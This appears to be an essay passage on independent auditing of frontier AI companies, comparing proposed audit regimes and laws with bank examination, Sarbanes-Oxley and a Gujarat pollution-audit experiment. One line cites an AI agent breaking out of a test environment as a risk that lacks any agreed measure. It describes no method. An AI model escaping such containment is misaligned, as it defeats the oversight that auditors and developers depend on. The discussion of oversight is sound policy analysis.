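An AI company's internal review gives outsiders little assurance, because they see only what the company decides to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors, with secure access to confidential information, verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. It sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would help readers distinguish a week of testing through a public interface from an examination of the company's records.

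Lawmakers have moved cautiously on audits. California's legislature removed a requirement for annual audits from its 2025 law on the most capable models before passing it. Illinois is due to require them from 2028. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, provides for a state registry of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A registry can identify who is doing the work and make misconduct easier to trace, but it does not show that auditors are competent unless someone tests them before enrolment or inspects their audits afterwards.

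In the European Union, a voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act commits developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one.

The American federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that no court can enforce. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

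Two companies have gone further by pledging to host evaluators. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators already inside a company may see a decision while the company can still change it, which gives them a clear advantage over those who arrive after an incident, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in.

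In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners working on site at JPMorgan, and they did not stop the London Whale trades. The Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left the Chief Investment Office's results out of some of its regular reports to the OCC, and that the examiners had been slow to challenge this. Embedded evaluators would therefore need a right to see records without relying on the company to select them, and permission to report serious problems outside the company. A confidentiality agreement that forbids such reports would leave them with little more influence than JPMorgan's own reviewers had.

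### Whether a company can pay its own auditor

Critics of private audits point out that an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason not to upset the client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after an accounting fraud.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. It also made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditors, though the company still pays them. The lead audit partner must change every five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can penalise them.

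These reforms reduced some obvious conflicts, but in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the board's inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Without inspections, nobody outside the firms would know of these failures, and AI auditing has no comparable inspector.

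The Act also requires managers to assess their own controls over what they disclose, but stating that controls work is much easier than finding out whether they do. On 10 May 2012, according to the SEC's later order against the bank, JPMorgan reported a loss of about $2 billion on the London Whale portfolio and stated that its disclosure controls were effective.

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence for changing who pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. Those auditors were about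 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with a regulator assigning the auditors. The main difficulty is that few people can audit a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. Random assignment works best when there are many qualified candidates. Auditors paid from a fund would also still depend on the companies for access. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs them to provide models and information.

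### Audits without a fixed standard

A pollution auditor can compare a measurement with a legal limit, and a financial auditor can apply accounting rules. AI auditors have no agreed limit on the probability that an AI agent will break out of a test environment, and no agreed way to measure it. They may end up checking only whether a company followed its own safety policy, so a company with vague promises could pass more easily than one with demanding ones.

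Supporters can fairly reply that standards often develop through practice. SR 11-7 had no universal pass mark either. Each bank set its own thresholds, and examiners could ask how it had justified them. Auditors can also establish many facts without a general standard, such as whether a company released the same model it tested. But banks' thresholds were more credible than an AI developer's would be, because a bank that sets them too loosely usually loses its own money.

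Another problem is that an AI company and its customers may alter a system several times between annual audits. Steptoe reports that the OCC recognises in its November framework that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes in this way. The older banking rules in SR 11-7 partly address this problem, as they called for new validation after any material change and separate inventory entries for important variants. An AI developer could apply this by repeating a fixed set of tests after every update, while human auditors concentrate on whether the tests still measure the right things. It is difficult to decide which changes count as material, and a repeat evaluation can still leave out what matters, as with MCAS.

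Banks also have a stronger financial reason than AI companies to check their models. The Federal Reserve and OCC based their advice partly on the fact that the bank as a whole bears the risk of its models. JPMorgan's shareholders paid for the London Whale trading losses, so its directors had a strong reason to want better reviewers afterwards, even if the traders did not. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, patients may suffer most of the harm while the developer loses little. An internal reviewer who wants to delay a release then has to argue against the company's financial interest without being able to point to a likely loss for the company.

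Fines and liability can shift some of that cost back to the developer, but they work poorly when harm is hard to trace or larger than the company could pay for. This strengthens the case for reviewers who answer to somebody outside the company, and it means AI developers cannot simply adopt SR 11-7 as it stood. A bank's reviewers needed enough influence to protect the bank from its own traders, while an AI developer's auditors may need a regulator that can stop a release that is profitable for the company but dangerous to others.
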